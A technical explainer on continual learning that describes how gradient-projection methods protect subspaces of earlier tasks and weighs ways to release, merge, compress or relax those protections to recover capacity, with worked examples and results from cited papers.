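# Retiring, merging or compressing protected subspaces to recover capacity in continually trained models

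## How protected subspaces work and why they fill up

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. Neural networks do this badly by default because gradient descent changes the weights to lower the error on the current examples, which degrades any earlier skill that relies on the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) describes the design problem as a balance between stability, the ability to retain past knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to adapt to new information.

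Some methods replay stored examples from old tasks, others add new parts to the network, and others penalise changes to individual weights that earlier tasks relied on. Another group of methods computes, after each task, a set of directions in a layer's input space (or parameter space) that matter for the task, and then blocks or reduces later updates along them. These directions make up the protected subspace. Each new task adds more of them, which leaves less room for new learning, so designers have begun to ask which old protections they could release, merge or compress. This is hard to decide because one protection may preserve skill at classifying flowers and another a model's refusal of harmful requests, yet both are stored as lists of vectors.

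Much of the recent work applies the idea to low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA that is added to it, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 64, the correction has about 524,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Because A has r rows, the correction depends on at most r directions of the input space, which makes adapters a convenient unit for measuring how much space a task takes up.

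### Projection in one linear layer

Take a layer that turns an input vector x into the output Wx, and train it with the squared error L = ½‖Wx − y‖². The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

∇L = (Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ,

where δ is the error vector. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. For a batch of examples the gradient is a sum of such terms, so each row is a weighted mixture of the batch's inputs and cannot point anywhere else. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from this fact. A non-linear activation or a different loss changes δ and leaves xᵀ alone, so the result holds for any fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, patches of the image take the place of x.

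Now let x_old be an input from a finished task. After an update ΔW the layer's output for it is Wx_old + ΔWx_old, and the second term is zero exactly when every row of ΔW is perpendicular to x_old. The trainer can enforce that. Let the columns of a matrix M be mutually perpendicular unit vectors that together span the old inputs; this list is the basis of the protected subspace. Replacing the gradient G by

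G − GMMᵀ

removes from each row the part that lies in the span and leaves the rest. This step is projection. If the trainer applies it in every layer, the whole network's output on old examples stays the same: the first layer gives the outputs it gave before, so the second layer receives the inputs it received before, and so on to the top.

The argument holds only if everything else in the network also stays fixed, so Saha and colleagues used networks without bias terms and reused the first task's batch-normalisation parameters for every later task. They also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can turn a projected gradient partly back towards the protected directions. Pham and colleagues avoid this by writing the update as UV, where U is a frozen basis of the open directions and only V is trained, so no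 optimiser can move the update outside those directions.

A layer with two inputs makes the geometry easy to picture, since its input space is a plane. Suppose all the old inputs lie on the horizontal axis, so that the axis is protected and the vertical direction is open. A new example at (0.6, 0.8), about 53° above the axis, produces gradient rows that are multiples of (0.6, 0.8). Projection cuts these to multiples of (0, 0.8), and 64% of the squared length survives. If the new example sits only 10° above the axis, 3% survives. Exactly one direction is open in both cases, yet the second task can make far less use of it. Capacity, in the sense that matters for new learning, is therefore the open directions weighted by how useful they are to the task at hand. (Computer memory for storing the basis is a separate matter.)

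### Gradient Projection Memory

Real activations from an old task would form a cloud in the plane, perhaps a long, thin one that runs through the origin at a slant to the axes. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction along which the cloud extends furthest, then the direction perpendicular to it. It gives each direction a singular value that measures the total extent of the points along it, and the square of that value is the direction's energy. If the two singular values are 10 and 2, the energies are 100 and 4, so the long axis accounts for 96% of the total. An energy threshold of 95% would protect only that direction and leave the other open. A threshold of 99% would protect both, and the layer could learn nothing more. People often call a direction's share of the energy "variance explained", but the term is loose because the SVD here measures distance from the origin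 rather than from the mean.

Saha and colleagues built Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) on these pieces. GPM trains the first task without constraint. The trainer then runs a small calibration set (100 to 300 examples in their experiments) through the network and, for each layer, collects the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. An SVD of R gives directions ordered by energy, and the trainer stores the smallest number of leading directions whose energy reaches the threshold. During the second task, the trainer applies the projection above to every gradient.

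When the second task ends, the trainer collects a fresh R from the new data only, and first subtracts what the basis already covers:

R̂ = R − MMᵀR.

This time the trainer takes the SVD of the remainder R̂ and adds just enough of its leading directions for the old basis and the new vectors together to reach the threshold on the new task's activations. The less a task resembles earlier ones, the larger the remainder and the more vectors it adds. The cycle then repeats, and no step removes a vector.

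Any threshold below 100% makes the protection approximate, because old inputs keep a small component along the open directions. Pham and colleagues show that the change in any old output is at most the largest singular value among the open directions times the size of the trained update. The 2021 experiments used thresholds of 95% or higher, and in a test on the CIFAR-100 image collection, lower values led to more forgetting. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies null-space projection to a model that handles both images and text, with the threshold set at 99%.

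On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, GPM reached 72.5% average accuracy with no measurable forgetting, while a network trained on all ten tasks at once reached 79.6%. The constraint causes part of that gap, but joint training also benefits from having all the data together.

The method relies on each task occupying few dimensions. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this, reporting a recovery subspace of about 8 dimensions in a 512-wide layer of an image network. However, *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that, even after an existing projection method was applied, the first-layer part of the new task's updates still aligned considerably with directions in which the old task's loss curves steeply. The paper attributes this to the backward pass, because the gradient is a product of inputs and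 error signals, and projection acts only on the inputs. New updates can therefore still do some damage to old tasks even when a large share of a layer's directions is reserved for them.

### Overlap between protections, and O-LoRA

How fast a basis grows depends on how much each new task's subspace overlaps the subspace the layer already protects. Principal angles measure this overlap. Two lines through the origin have one principal angle, the ordinary angle between them. Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space have two. The first is 0° because the planes share a line, and the second is the tilt of one plane against the other. In general, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and each further angle is the smallest among pairs perpendicular to those already chosen. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the two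 bases as columns, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) combines the angles into one score, in effect the average squared cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other.

An angle near 90° between two subspaces is hard to interpret without a baseline. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) compared 36 directions that a network had specialised to one domain with 36 it had specialised to another, and found a median principal angle of about 86°. Random subspaces gave angles between 85° and 90°, so chance would produce most of that separation in a high-dimensional space. The more informative result is that the two domains shared about 5 of the 36 directions.

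*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) extended the approach to language models under the name O-LoRA. The trainer gives each task its own adapter, freezes the earlier adapters, and trains the new one in a subspace perpendicular to theirs. The method uses the directions of the old adapters as a proxy for what the old tasks rely on, so it needs no calibration set.

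The constraint is also softer than projection. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) and *Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) both describe the goal as a zero matrix product between the new adapter's factor and each old one. Training pursues this by adding the squared entries of that product to the loss, which discourages overlap but still allows it. How strongly it does so depends on the penalty weight, which has to be tuned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* tried penalty weights up to 5 and chose 0.005, the value that reduced overlap on five calibration facts without lowering accuracy. Even perfect perpendicularity between adapters does not guarantee unchanged old outputs. That would require the old inputs to be perpendicular to the directions the new adapter responds to, and the penalty is computed without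 using the inputs.

### Counting the directions

If a layer has d input directions and every task adds r new ones to the basis, no free directions remain after d/r tasks, rounded up. With a width of 4,096 and 64 directions per task, the limit is 64 tasks. *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives the same limit for its orthogonal adapters, about 80 tasks at width 5,120 and rank 64, and concludes that supporting more would require "subspace recycling" or a bigger model. Under hard projection, once the basis spans all d input directions, MMᵀ is the identity matrix, so every projected gradient is zero and the layer is frozen. Under O-LoRA's penalty, training can continue after that point, but every new adapter must overlap the old ones.

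The count assumes that each task's directions are all new, as expected if they were drawn at random. Related tasks share directions, so they use up capacity more slowly. If half of each later task's 64 directions already lie in the protected subspace, the first task adds 64, every later one adds 32, and the same layer lasts until task 127.

Saha and colleagues published the counts for two sequences of ten tasks. One sequence used handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task (permuted MNIST), and the other used successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes.

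| Sequence and layer | Width | Added by task 1 | Added by task 10 | Protected after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 784 | 81 | 31 | 543 (69%) |
| Digits, second layer | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 (100%) |
| Digits, third layer | 100 | 41 | 0 | 88 (88%) |
| CIFAR-100, first convolution | 48 | 7 | 1 | 22 (46%) |
| CIFAR-100, second convolution | 576 | 125 | 45 | 417 (72%) |
| CIFAR-100, third convolution | 512 | 197 | 26 | 473 (92%) |
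| CIFAR-100, first fully connected | 1,024 | 80 | 86 | 769 (75%) |
| CIFAR-100, second fully connected | 2,048 | 98 | 113 | 1,012 (49%) |

The second layer of the digit network was full after the sixth task. Under the simple count, with 60 directions for the first task, it would have filled at the second. The network still learned four more tasks with that layer frozen, since new learning could go into the first layer, which had 241 open directions even at the end. It averaged 93.9% accuracy over all ten tasks, against 96.7% for joint training.

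In the last CIFAR-100 layer, by contrast, the protected subspace grew by roughly a hundred directions per task with no sign of slowing, partly because the experimenters raised the threshold from 0.970 to 0.997 over the sequence. At that rate, it would fill all 2,048 of the layer's directions in about twenty tasks.

Similarity between tasks matters at least as much as their number. With one network design, twenty tasks drawn from miniImageNet photographs used 76% of the maximum basis size, while five unrelated datasets, from street-view house numbers to clothing, used 78% even at a lower energy threshold. Saha and colleagues concluded that a fixed network could not learn hundreds of such dissimilar tasks this way.

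*LoRASpace* (2026) measured a much larger set of 196 rank-16 adapters for a language model with layers 1,024 wide. By the d/r estimate, 64 adapters should have filled a layer. Beyond 64, each adapter still added about one new direction, and all 196 together spanned 810 directions, or 79% of the width. Real adapters evidently share much of their structure, so d/r underestimates how many will fit. But these were separate adapters. A sequence in which a penalty pushed each new adapter away from its predecessors would presumably use up the space faster.

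### Whether the space runs out in practice

*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (Jo and Kim, 2025) most directly denies that exhaustion is a practical problem. Its method, NuSA-CL, stores no basis. Before each task, it takes the SVD of the current weight matrix, sets aside the leading directions that hold, for example, 95% of the squared weight, and treats the remaining directions as the null space. It then trains a small matrix (at most 128 by 128 in the main experiments) that acts only within that null space and adds the result to the weights. The next task starts with a new SVD of the updated weights.

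Jo and Kim ran this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, over a sequence of eleven image datasets. The layer they describe as the most saturated, the output projection of the vision encoder, began with about 321 null directions out of 768 and still had about 314 after ten of the datasets. Both figures are averages over the encoder's layers. The "most saturated" label is questionable, since the matching projection in the text encoder had only 193 null directions left out of 512, a smaller share. On a 50-step CIFAR-100 sequence, the counts hardly changed. Jo and Kim write that the null space is "a low-energy spectral region, not a finite, empty container".

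These figures show that the tail of the weight spectrum survives training. They are weaker evidence that new tasks can keep entering it without harming old ones. In Jo and Kim's own control, ordinary LoRA, which protects nothing, left the same vision projection with about 320 null directions, an even steadier count, but ended with lower final accuracy across the eleven datasets (79.9% against 82.8%). They explain LoRA's flat count as overwriting within the dominant directions. That may be right, but it means a model can forget old tasks while the count stays stable. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* found something similar in a different setting, where the dimension of the added subspace stayed at 36 even after later training had destroyed the function the model had learned.

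NuSA-CL also keeps no record of which tail directions earlier tasks used. A small update leaves the singular values in those directions small, so the next SVD selects much the same region and a later task can overwrite an earlier one. The accuracy tables are loosely consistent with this. Accuracy on aircraft recognition, the first task, fell from 49.7% after its own training to 35.0% after all eleven tasks, although every other task lost less than three points. GPM fills up because it permanently protects every vector in its basis, whereas NuSA-CL protects only the directions that currently dominate the weights. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how long a method with permanent protection can last. Jo and Kim also leave open what happens to NuSA-CL in much longer sequences, where the null directions "may saturate".

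The opposing worry is that the remaining directions may be of little use to the new task. *BISECT* (2026) formalizes this as spectral starvation. Suppose an adapter's input side is frozen within the open directions, so that only its output side can learn. If the new task's energy along each open direction is at most ε, the gradient that reaches the output side is at most √(rε) times the gradient at the layer's output. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore lowers this bound by a factor of 10. *BISECT* argues that natural images share their dominant features across tasks, so the directions that earlier tasks left open tend to be ones that the next task hardly uses either. In the two-dimensional picture, this corresponds to the new example at 10° above the protected axis.

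A higher learning rate can offset a small gradient, so a limit on the gradient does not by itself limit learning. However, changing a new output through a direction in which the new inputs have only a small component requires large weights along that direction. By the bound of Pham and colleagues, the possible disturbance to old outputs grows in proportion to those weights.

Experiments suggest that working in weak directions reduces accuracy, by an amount that varies a good deal. Jo and Kim compared adapters confined to the tail of the weight spectrum with adapters started from its top. The tail adapters were 1.6 percentage points less accurate on the task in training at rank 32 and about a tenth of a point less accurate at rank 256, but they produced less forgetting at every rank. When Jo and Kim shrank the null space by raising the energy cutoff from 95% to 99.9%, final accuracy fell from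 82.8% to 79.2%. These results suggest at most a mild shortage of capacity, though the tail of the weights may not match the tail of past inputs, where *BISECT* finds the problem.

*OrthoSkillVLA* (2026), which teaches robot policies one skill after another, varied the number of directions each skill could use. Increasing it from 64 to 96 added directions that were formally open but carried little of the new skill's gradient energy. The measure of new learning rose by 0.01, but the measure of forgetting more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.29, and the final success rate fell from 83.5% to 74.1%.

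*LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing continual-learning methods, lists limited plasticity as a weakness of both GPM and Adam-NSCL, which uses the smallest singular values to find directions still open to updates. But poor learning late in a sequence does not by itself show that protected directions have used up the space. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained with ordinary backpropagation and no protected subspace also lost the ability to learn new tasks. In a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, the loss curved in many directions at the start of task 50 but in only a few by task 300. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that retained knowledge can itself slow later learning. To attribute poor learning to the protected basis, an experimenter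 needs to record how much of each gradient the projection removes and repeat the same tasks without the projection.

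## What counts as recovering capacity

If such a test shows that projection is limiting learning on the new task, the trainer can loosen the protection in four ways: release, merging, dropping weak directions, and relaxation. Each changes the rule for future updates and leaves the current weights unchanged. They differ in what the trainer can still guarantee about outputs on old tasks.

That promise comes down to the bound of Pham and colleagues, written here for a single old input x. With P = MMᵀ and a total update ΔW from projected training,

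‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖(I − P)x‖,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the update's largest singular value. The last factor, the length of the part of x that lies outside the protected subspace, is the exposure of x. An input with zero exposure keeps its output however long training continues. With an exposure of 0.1, the output can move by at most a tenth of ‖ΔW‖.

### Four operations on one small layer

In this example, a layer has ten input directions, e₁ to e₁₀, and two finished tasks. Task A's inputs span e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄. Task B's inputs span e₁, e₅, e₆ and a direction b, which lies 10° from e₄, tilted towards e₇. The two bases contain eight vectors in total, but they share e₁, so together they span seven directions (e₁ to e₇) and leave three open. Every old input has length 1 and starts with no exposure.

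| Operation | Directions blocked | Directions open | Old inputs affected | Their exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | None | 0 |
| Release e₅ | 6 | 4 | B's along e₅ | 1 |
| Retire task B | 4 | 6 | B's along e₅ and e₆; B's along b | 1; 0.17 |
| Merge e₄ and b | 6 | 4 | A's along e₄, B's along b | 0.09 |
| Compress A by dropping e₃ | 6 | 4 | A's along e₃ | 1 |
| Relax e₆ to a weight of 0.9 | 6, and a seventh in part | 3 | B's along e₆ | No fixed limit |

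Release ends the protection of a direction. If the trainer releases e₅, task B loses its guarantee for every input with a component along e₅, but task A keeps its guarantee because none of its inputs has a component there. Retirement releases a task's whole protection. Retiring task B frees only three of the four directions in its basis, because task A also needs e₁.

To retire one task without exposing another, the trainer needs a separate basis for each task. In GPM, Saha and colleagues keep one running list without repeats, so task A would contribute e₁ to e₄ and task B only e₅ to e₇. Deleting A's four entries to retire it would also expose B along e₁ and nearly all of b.

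Merging replaces two or more stored bases with one that approximates them all. Deleting the duplicate copy of e₁ shortens the list from eight vectors to seven but frees no directions, because the span stays the same. Freeing a direction requires an approximation, such as replacing e₄ and b with the single direction halfway between them. That direction is 5° from each, so the exposure is sin 5°, or about 0.09. Both tasks lose exact protection, but their exposure is still bounded. If e₄ and b had been 60° apart, the exposure would have been 0.5.

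Compression represents the same protection with fewer directions or weaker constraints. Suppose e₃ carries 1% of the energy in task A's calibration set. An energy threshold of 99% then allows the trainer to drop it, and the mean squared exposure of the calibration inputs is only 0.01. This guarantee covers only the average, not an unusual input that lies wholly along e₃. Dropping e₃ is mechanically the same as releasing it, but a trainer who releases e₃ accepts that outputs along it may change, while one who compresses still claims that task A is safe and so needs to test it.

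Relaxation is compression by weaker constraints. The trainer keeps all seven vectors but replaces the projection with

G − GMΛMᵀ,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per direction. A weight of 1 blocks the direction and a weight of 0 releases it; scaled projection methods use values in between. At 0.9, a tenth of the gradient along e₆ gets through. This limits each step but puts no limit on the total. With a steady gradient, ten relaxed steps move the weights along e₆ as far as one unprotected step would. Relaxation therefore slows the loss of old behaviour, and unless the trainer also limits the length of training it gives no bound on how much is lost.

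### Whether a freed direction is useful

Releasing e₅, merging e₄ with b and dropping e₃ each leave four directions open, but they may help the next task by very different amounts. Suppose the new task's gradient rows are multiples of 0.8e₅ + 0.6e₈. Before any change, projection leaves 36% of their squared length. Releasing e₅ raises this to 100%, while dropping e₃ leaves it at 36%.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *LW2G*, measure the obstruction by the angle between the original gradient and its projection, which they call Hinder Forward Capability. In this example the angle starts at 53°. Releasing e₅ reduces it to 0°, while losing e₃ leaves it unchanged. According to their theorem, the angle becomes strictly smaller whenever the projection keeps more directions, but the e₃ case shows that this holds only if the gradient has some component along the added directions. A claim of recovered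 capacity should therefore include this angle, or the surviving share of the gradient, measured on the new task before and after the change.

In this example, releasing e₅ helps because the new task's gradients are large along e₅, but those gradients will also quickly change how the model uses e₅ for task B.

Before giving up any protection, a trainer can check whether the new task is making good use of the directions that are already open. *InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) places each new adapter along the open directions that the new task's inputs use most. On twenty tasks drawn from ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of everyday objects, this reached a final accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 68.8% for adapters placed along random open directions. Adapters that followed the new task's inputs but ignored the protected subspace reached only 40.7%. Choosing better among the open directions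 therefore added about two points without reducing protection.

The adapter itself may also limit how much a model can learn. Each *InfLoRA* adapter could use only ten directions in that experiment, so freeing more would not have let it use an eleventh. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* argues that confining a task to one fixed low-rank subspace reduces what the model can learn. Its method instead trains each task in a series of subspaces, all perpendicular to the subspace of earlier tasks.

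### Saving storage without freeing directions

A basis of k vectors in d dimensions takes kd numbers to store, or 70 for the seven protected directions in the example. The trainer could instead store a basis N for the three open directions, which takes 30 numbers, and get the same projected gradient, because GNNᵀ equals G − GMMᵀ exactly.

*InfLoRA* does this with Dual Gradient Projection Memory (DualGPM), which Liang and Li had introduced a year earlier. While the protected subspace fills less than half of the layer, DualGPM stores its basis and extends it as GPM does. Once the subspace fills more than half, DualGPM uses an SVD of the stored basis to find the perpendicular directions and stores those instead. After each later task, it finds the main directions that the task's inputs occupy within the open space and removes them from the stored set. The number of stored vectors is therefore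 the smaller of k and d − k, and in a layer 768 wide it never exceeds 384.

Once more than half of a layer's directions are protected, storage falls as more are added. A completely frozen layer would need no stored vectors, so a designer who tracked only memory use would mistake the loss of the last open directions for improvement.

Liang and Li acknowledge that the room for new tasks keeps shrinking. What controls the rate is the energy threshold, which they set for task t of T at

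ε + (1 − ε)t/T,

with ε between 0.95 and 0.99 depending on the dataset and the variant. The threshold starts just above ε and reaches 1 at the final task, so the rule needs to know the number of tasks in advance. Under this schedule the open space stayed well above zero in their experiments. They also fold each finished adapter into the main weights, which keeps the added parameters at the size of a single adapter. This too saves only storage, and it makes the adapter hard to take out again unless someone has kept a copy.

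Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Gradient Projection for Memory-Efficient Continual Learning*, shrink the stored vectors by quantisation, which means writing each number with fewer bits. Their method, QGPM, has two further parts: a sketching step that makes the SVD cheaper, and a relaxed projection meant to offset the rounding errors. The most detailed figures here come from Papernotes' *Quantized Gradient Projection for Memory-Efficient Continual Learning*, an unofficial and apparently machine-written summary, so they need checking against the paper itself. It gives these results for ten tasks from CIFAR-100:

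| Stored basis | Memory | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 3.13 MB | 71.1% | 1.0 |
| 8-bit | 0.81 MB | 70.7% | 0.8 |
| 4-bit | 0.48 MB | 69.7% | 2.6 |
| Full precision, held to the 8-bit budget | 0.81 MB | 64.6% | 12.9 |

Rounding the stored basis to 8 bits saves three-quarters of the memory but does not change the number of protected directions. At full precision, the same memory budget holds only about a quarter as many numbers, so the trainer must leave many directions unprotected. This frees those directions, but the network forgets about thirteen times as much as it does with the full basis.

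Separately, the relaxed projection lets through part of the gradient along stored vectors that rounding has changed. According to Papernotes, each stored vector gets an error score of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the rounded vector and the original, and its weight in the projection is 1 minus α times that score. If rounding turns a vector by 2.6°, the score is about 0.001, so with α = 80 about 8% of the gradient along that vector gets through.

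In an ablation with coarse rounding, raising α from 0 to 80 improved final accuracy from 44.2% to 67.3% and cut forgetting from 20.7 points to 2.9. Freed capacity alone would not explain the drop in forgetting. A more likely reason is that rounded vectors are no longer exactly perpendicular, so subtracting their full contribution pushes the gradient into other protected directions. Relaxing the protection further, by raising α to 200, looks more like a trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining old ones. Forgetting rose by more than four points, to 7.3. Adding forgetting to final accuracy suggests that accuracy on each task just after training rose by only about two points, from about 70% to about 72%.

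Memory savings matter more in some settings than in others. In *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that memory is cheap in modern computing environments and that processor time is the main cost. Their argument is about stored training examples, but it partly applies to protected subspaces too. A full basis for a layer holds as many numbers as a square weight matrix of the same width, which a data centre can store more easily than a phone can.

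### Release and unlearning

Releasing a protected subspace doesn't change the weights, so the model's outputs are the same immediately afterward. The old behaviour persists until a later update overwrites it, which may take many tasks or never happen. Unlearning, by contrast, changes the weights to remove the behaviour.

For example, *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deals with a stream of requests to delete things, such as private faces, from an image model. It counts a deletion as successful if the model loses its old mapping from inputs to outputs for the deleted data but keeps it for the rest. The trainer fits small adapters that raise the error on the classes to forget and lower it on the classes to keep, with a penalty that restricts the change to a few blocks of the network. In one demonstration on an object detector, the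 first request removed classes such as dogs and keyboards and the next removed people and chairs, while the detector continued to find other objects.

This procedure needs examples of what to delete, though a handful per class can be enough, and anyone can check the result by testing the model on those classes. Release needs no such examples and has no comparable test, because it sets no target for the old behaviour. Releasing the directions that protect a dangerous skill does not make the model lose that skill. If a developer wants to keep a refusal behaviour, finding it intact straight after a release does not show that it will last.

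Projection can block unlearning. A layer's weight gradients lie in the span of its inputs, so if the protected subspace contains the inputs a trainer wants the model to unlearn, projection removes the entire unlearning gradient in that layer. The trainer must first release those directions or switch projection off. Unlearning alone doesn't free any capacity, because the basis still blocks the same directions after the behaviour they served is gone.

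### Adding parameters instead

Enlarging the model can create room for new learning while leaving every old protection in place, but some additions create none. If a new adapter reads the same inputs as the old layer and adds its result to the same output, the layer still has d input directions, and the adapter must still avoid the protected ones. A designer can get around this by widening the layer or by switching each adapter on only for the inputs it was trained for.

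Widening a layer from 4,096 to 5,120 units adds 1,024 directions, enough for sixteen more tasks at 64 directions each. It also makes a square weight matrix 56% larger, which increases the computation for every input. If the new units respond to old inputs, the trainer needs fresh calibration data from the old tasks to know which of the added directions are safe to use.

With switched adapters, old inputs never pass through the new adapter as long as the system chooses correctly, so there is no interference. For a 4,096-wide matrix, 32 adapters of rank 64 take as much space as the matrix, but storage is probably the smaller problem. Feng and colleagues, who work with sets of learned prompt vectors rather than adapters, point out that the system must guess which task each input belongs to, that the guess gets harder as the pool grows, and that a wrong guess noticeably lowers accuracy. Training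 tasks in isolation also prevents what is learned on one from helping another. If only one adapter carries the refusal behaviour, a harmful request that activates another adapter may not be refused.

*LW2G* adds a new set only when all the existing ones would obstruct the new task too much. For each set in the pool, it computes the angle between the task's gradient and the projection of that gradient. It compares these angles with a threshold derived from the pre-trained model's features, which estimates the obstruction the task would meet if there were no earlier tasks. If every angle exceeds the threshold, the method creates a new set. Otherwise, it reuses the set with the smallest angle and trains it under projection.

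Other methods try to use less space in the first place. *Parameter-efficient Continual Learning for Enhancing Plasticity without Forgetting under Limited Model Capacity* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) has each task reuse existing parameters first, then uses reinforcement learning to decide how many new ones to allocate. It reports gains of up to 7.67% in mean accuracy, and up to 14.92% on complex tasks later in the sequence, where a shortage of capacity would hurt most. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng et al., 2026) penalises changes to important weights in low-rank adapters and reports a better balance of stability and plasticity than existing low-rank methods. Such a penalty never fully blocks updates in any direction, but it doesn't guarantee that old outputs stay exactly the same.

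## Compressing a protected set by discarding or relaxing weak directions

A few strong directions tend to hold most of the energy in a protected subspace, while the many others are weak. Hard projection blocks them all completely, so the weak directions take up much of the capacity but account for little of what the old tasks use. A trainer can compress the set by dropping the weakest directions (truncation) or by relaxing them.

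### What truncation still guarantees

Truncation gives up exact protection of old outputs, which *Janus-LoRA* (2026) calls the "zero-interference" constraint, and leaves a limit on the average disturbance. Let E be the total energy of the old inputs x₁ to xₙ, the sum of their squared lengths, and suppose the kept directions hold a share e of it. The squared exposures of the inputs then add up to (1 − e)E. By the earlier bound, each output changes by at most ‖ΔW‖ times its input's exposure. Squaring that and adding it up over all the inputs gives

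‖ΔWx₁‖² + … + ‖ΔWxₙ‖² ≤ (1 − e) · ‖ΔW‖² · E.

Suppose there are 200 old inputs of length 1, so that E = 200, and the later updates add up to a ΔW of size 1. Without protection, each output could move by as much as 1. A 95% energy threshold limits the total squared change to 10, or 0.05 per input, so the typical (root-mean-square) change is at most 0.22. A 99% threshold limits the total to 2 and the typical change to 0.1. Discarding a fifth as much energy therefore cuts the limit on the typical change only by about half. A 99% threshold still lets outputs typically move a tenth as far as they could without protection, and reducing that to a hundredth would take a threshold of 99.99%.

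In practice the change is usually smaller, because an update reaches the bound only if its largest effect falls exactly on the discarded energy. But the bound concerns the average input. At 95%, the 10 units of discarded energy could come equally from all 200 inputs, each with an exposure of 0.22, or entirely from ten inputs that lie wholly outside the protected subspace, while the other 190 keep exact protection. The bound is the same in both cases, so an energy threshold can drop a rare behaviour without much effect on the average.

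The bound also depends on the size of ΔW but does not limit it, so the allowed change can grow over many updates. If ten later tasks each contribute an update of size 1 and all the updates point in the same direction, the total has size 10, and the typical change allowed with 99% of the energy kept rises from 0.1 to 1. Unrelated updates partly cancel, so the change tends to grow with the square root of the number of tasks, reaching about 0.3 after ten. Losses from repeated compression also accumulate. Compressing the same protection ten times leaves about 90% of the original energy if each round keeps 99% of what remains, and about 60% if each round keeps 95%.

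Stacking layers adds a further error, because the derivation covers a single layer whose old inputs stay fixed. Once the first layer's outputs shift slightly, the second layer receives inputs that were not in its calibration set.

Some methods keep the same number of directions in every layer instead of using an energy threshold. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) objects that the distribution of energy differs substantially between layers. With a fixed count, the e in the bound therefore varies by layer instead of being set directly.

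Some evidence suggests that GPM protects too much. In *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) varied GPM's threshold on CIFAR-100 and found that average final accuracy dropped noticeably once the threshold reached about 0.97. That average includes the old tasks, so the stricter thresholds reduced new learning more than they improved retention.

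### Scaled Gradient Projection

Truncation treats a direction as either fully protected or fully open. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, introduced a graded version, SGP. It builds the basis as GPM does, then gives each direction an importance between 0 and 1:

λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ_max).

Here σᵢ is the direction's singular value, σ_max is the largest one for the task, and α is a setting the trainer chooses. The importances λᵢ are the weights in the relaxed projection G − GMΛMᵀ, so a share 1 − λᵢ of the gradient along direction i gets through. The strongest direction always has importance 1. As α grows, the other importances approach 1 and SGP approaches GPM.

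Suppose a task has three directions with singular values 10, 5 and 2:

| Singular value | Share of energy | Importance (α = 1) | Gradient let through (α = 1) | Gradient let through (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.5% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 0.67 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.33 | 67% | 27% |

Truncation at 95% would drop the third direction from the protected set and block updates along the other two. To compare the damage, suppose that unprotected training would move the weights by one unit along each direction. The total squared change in old outputs is the sum, over the directions, of squared movement times energy. This total is 129 with no protection and 4 with truncation. With SGP at α = 1 it is 4.6, of which 2.8 comes from the second direction and 1.8 from the third. SGP lets the new task partly use two directions instead of fully using one, with nearly the same change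 in old outputs.

That comparison assumes that training lasts equally long in both cases. Longer training could move the weights a full unit along both relaxed directions and raise the disturbance to 29, whereas truncation would still prevent any movement along the second direction.

After each task, SGP measures how much energy the new inputs carry along each stored direction, converts it to an importance with the same formula, and adds this to the old importance, up to a maximum of 1. A direction with importance 0.33 after one task might reach 0.73 after the next and 1 after a third, which closes it completely. Directions that many tasks use therefore close first. Importance never falls, so SGP also loses capacity over time, but more slowly than GPM. Saha and Roy found that after twenty tasks, about 37% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier had closed completely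 in one network, and about 18% in another network.

### The relaxing space

SGP loosens a direction when the old tasks use it weakly, whether or not the new task needs it. Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection (ROGO), by Yang and colleagues, instead chooses directions based on the new task. It finds the main directions of the new task's gradients, then searches the protected subspace for directions close to them. It adds the closest one to a "relaxing space" if the angle is below a limit, and repeats until no direction qualifies. The relaxing space can never have more dimensions than the initial set of gradient directions. ROGO repeats the search after a few epochs because gradients shift during training.

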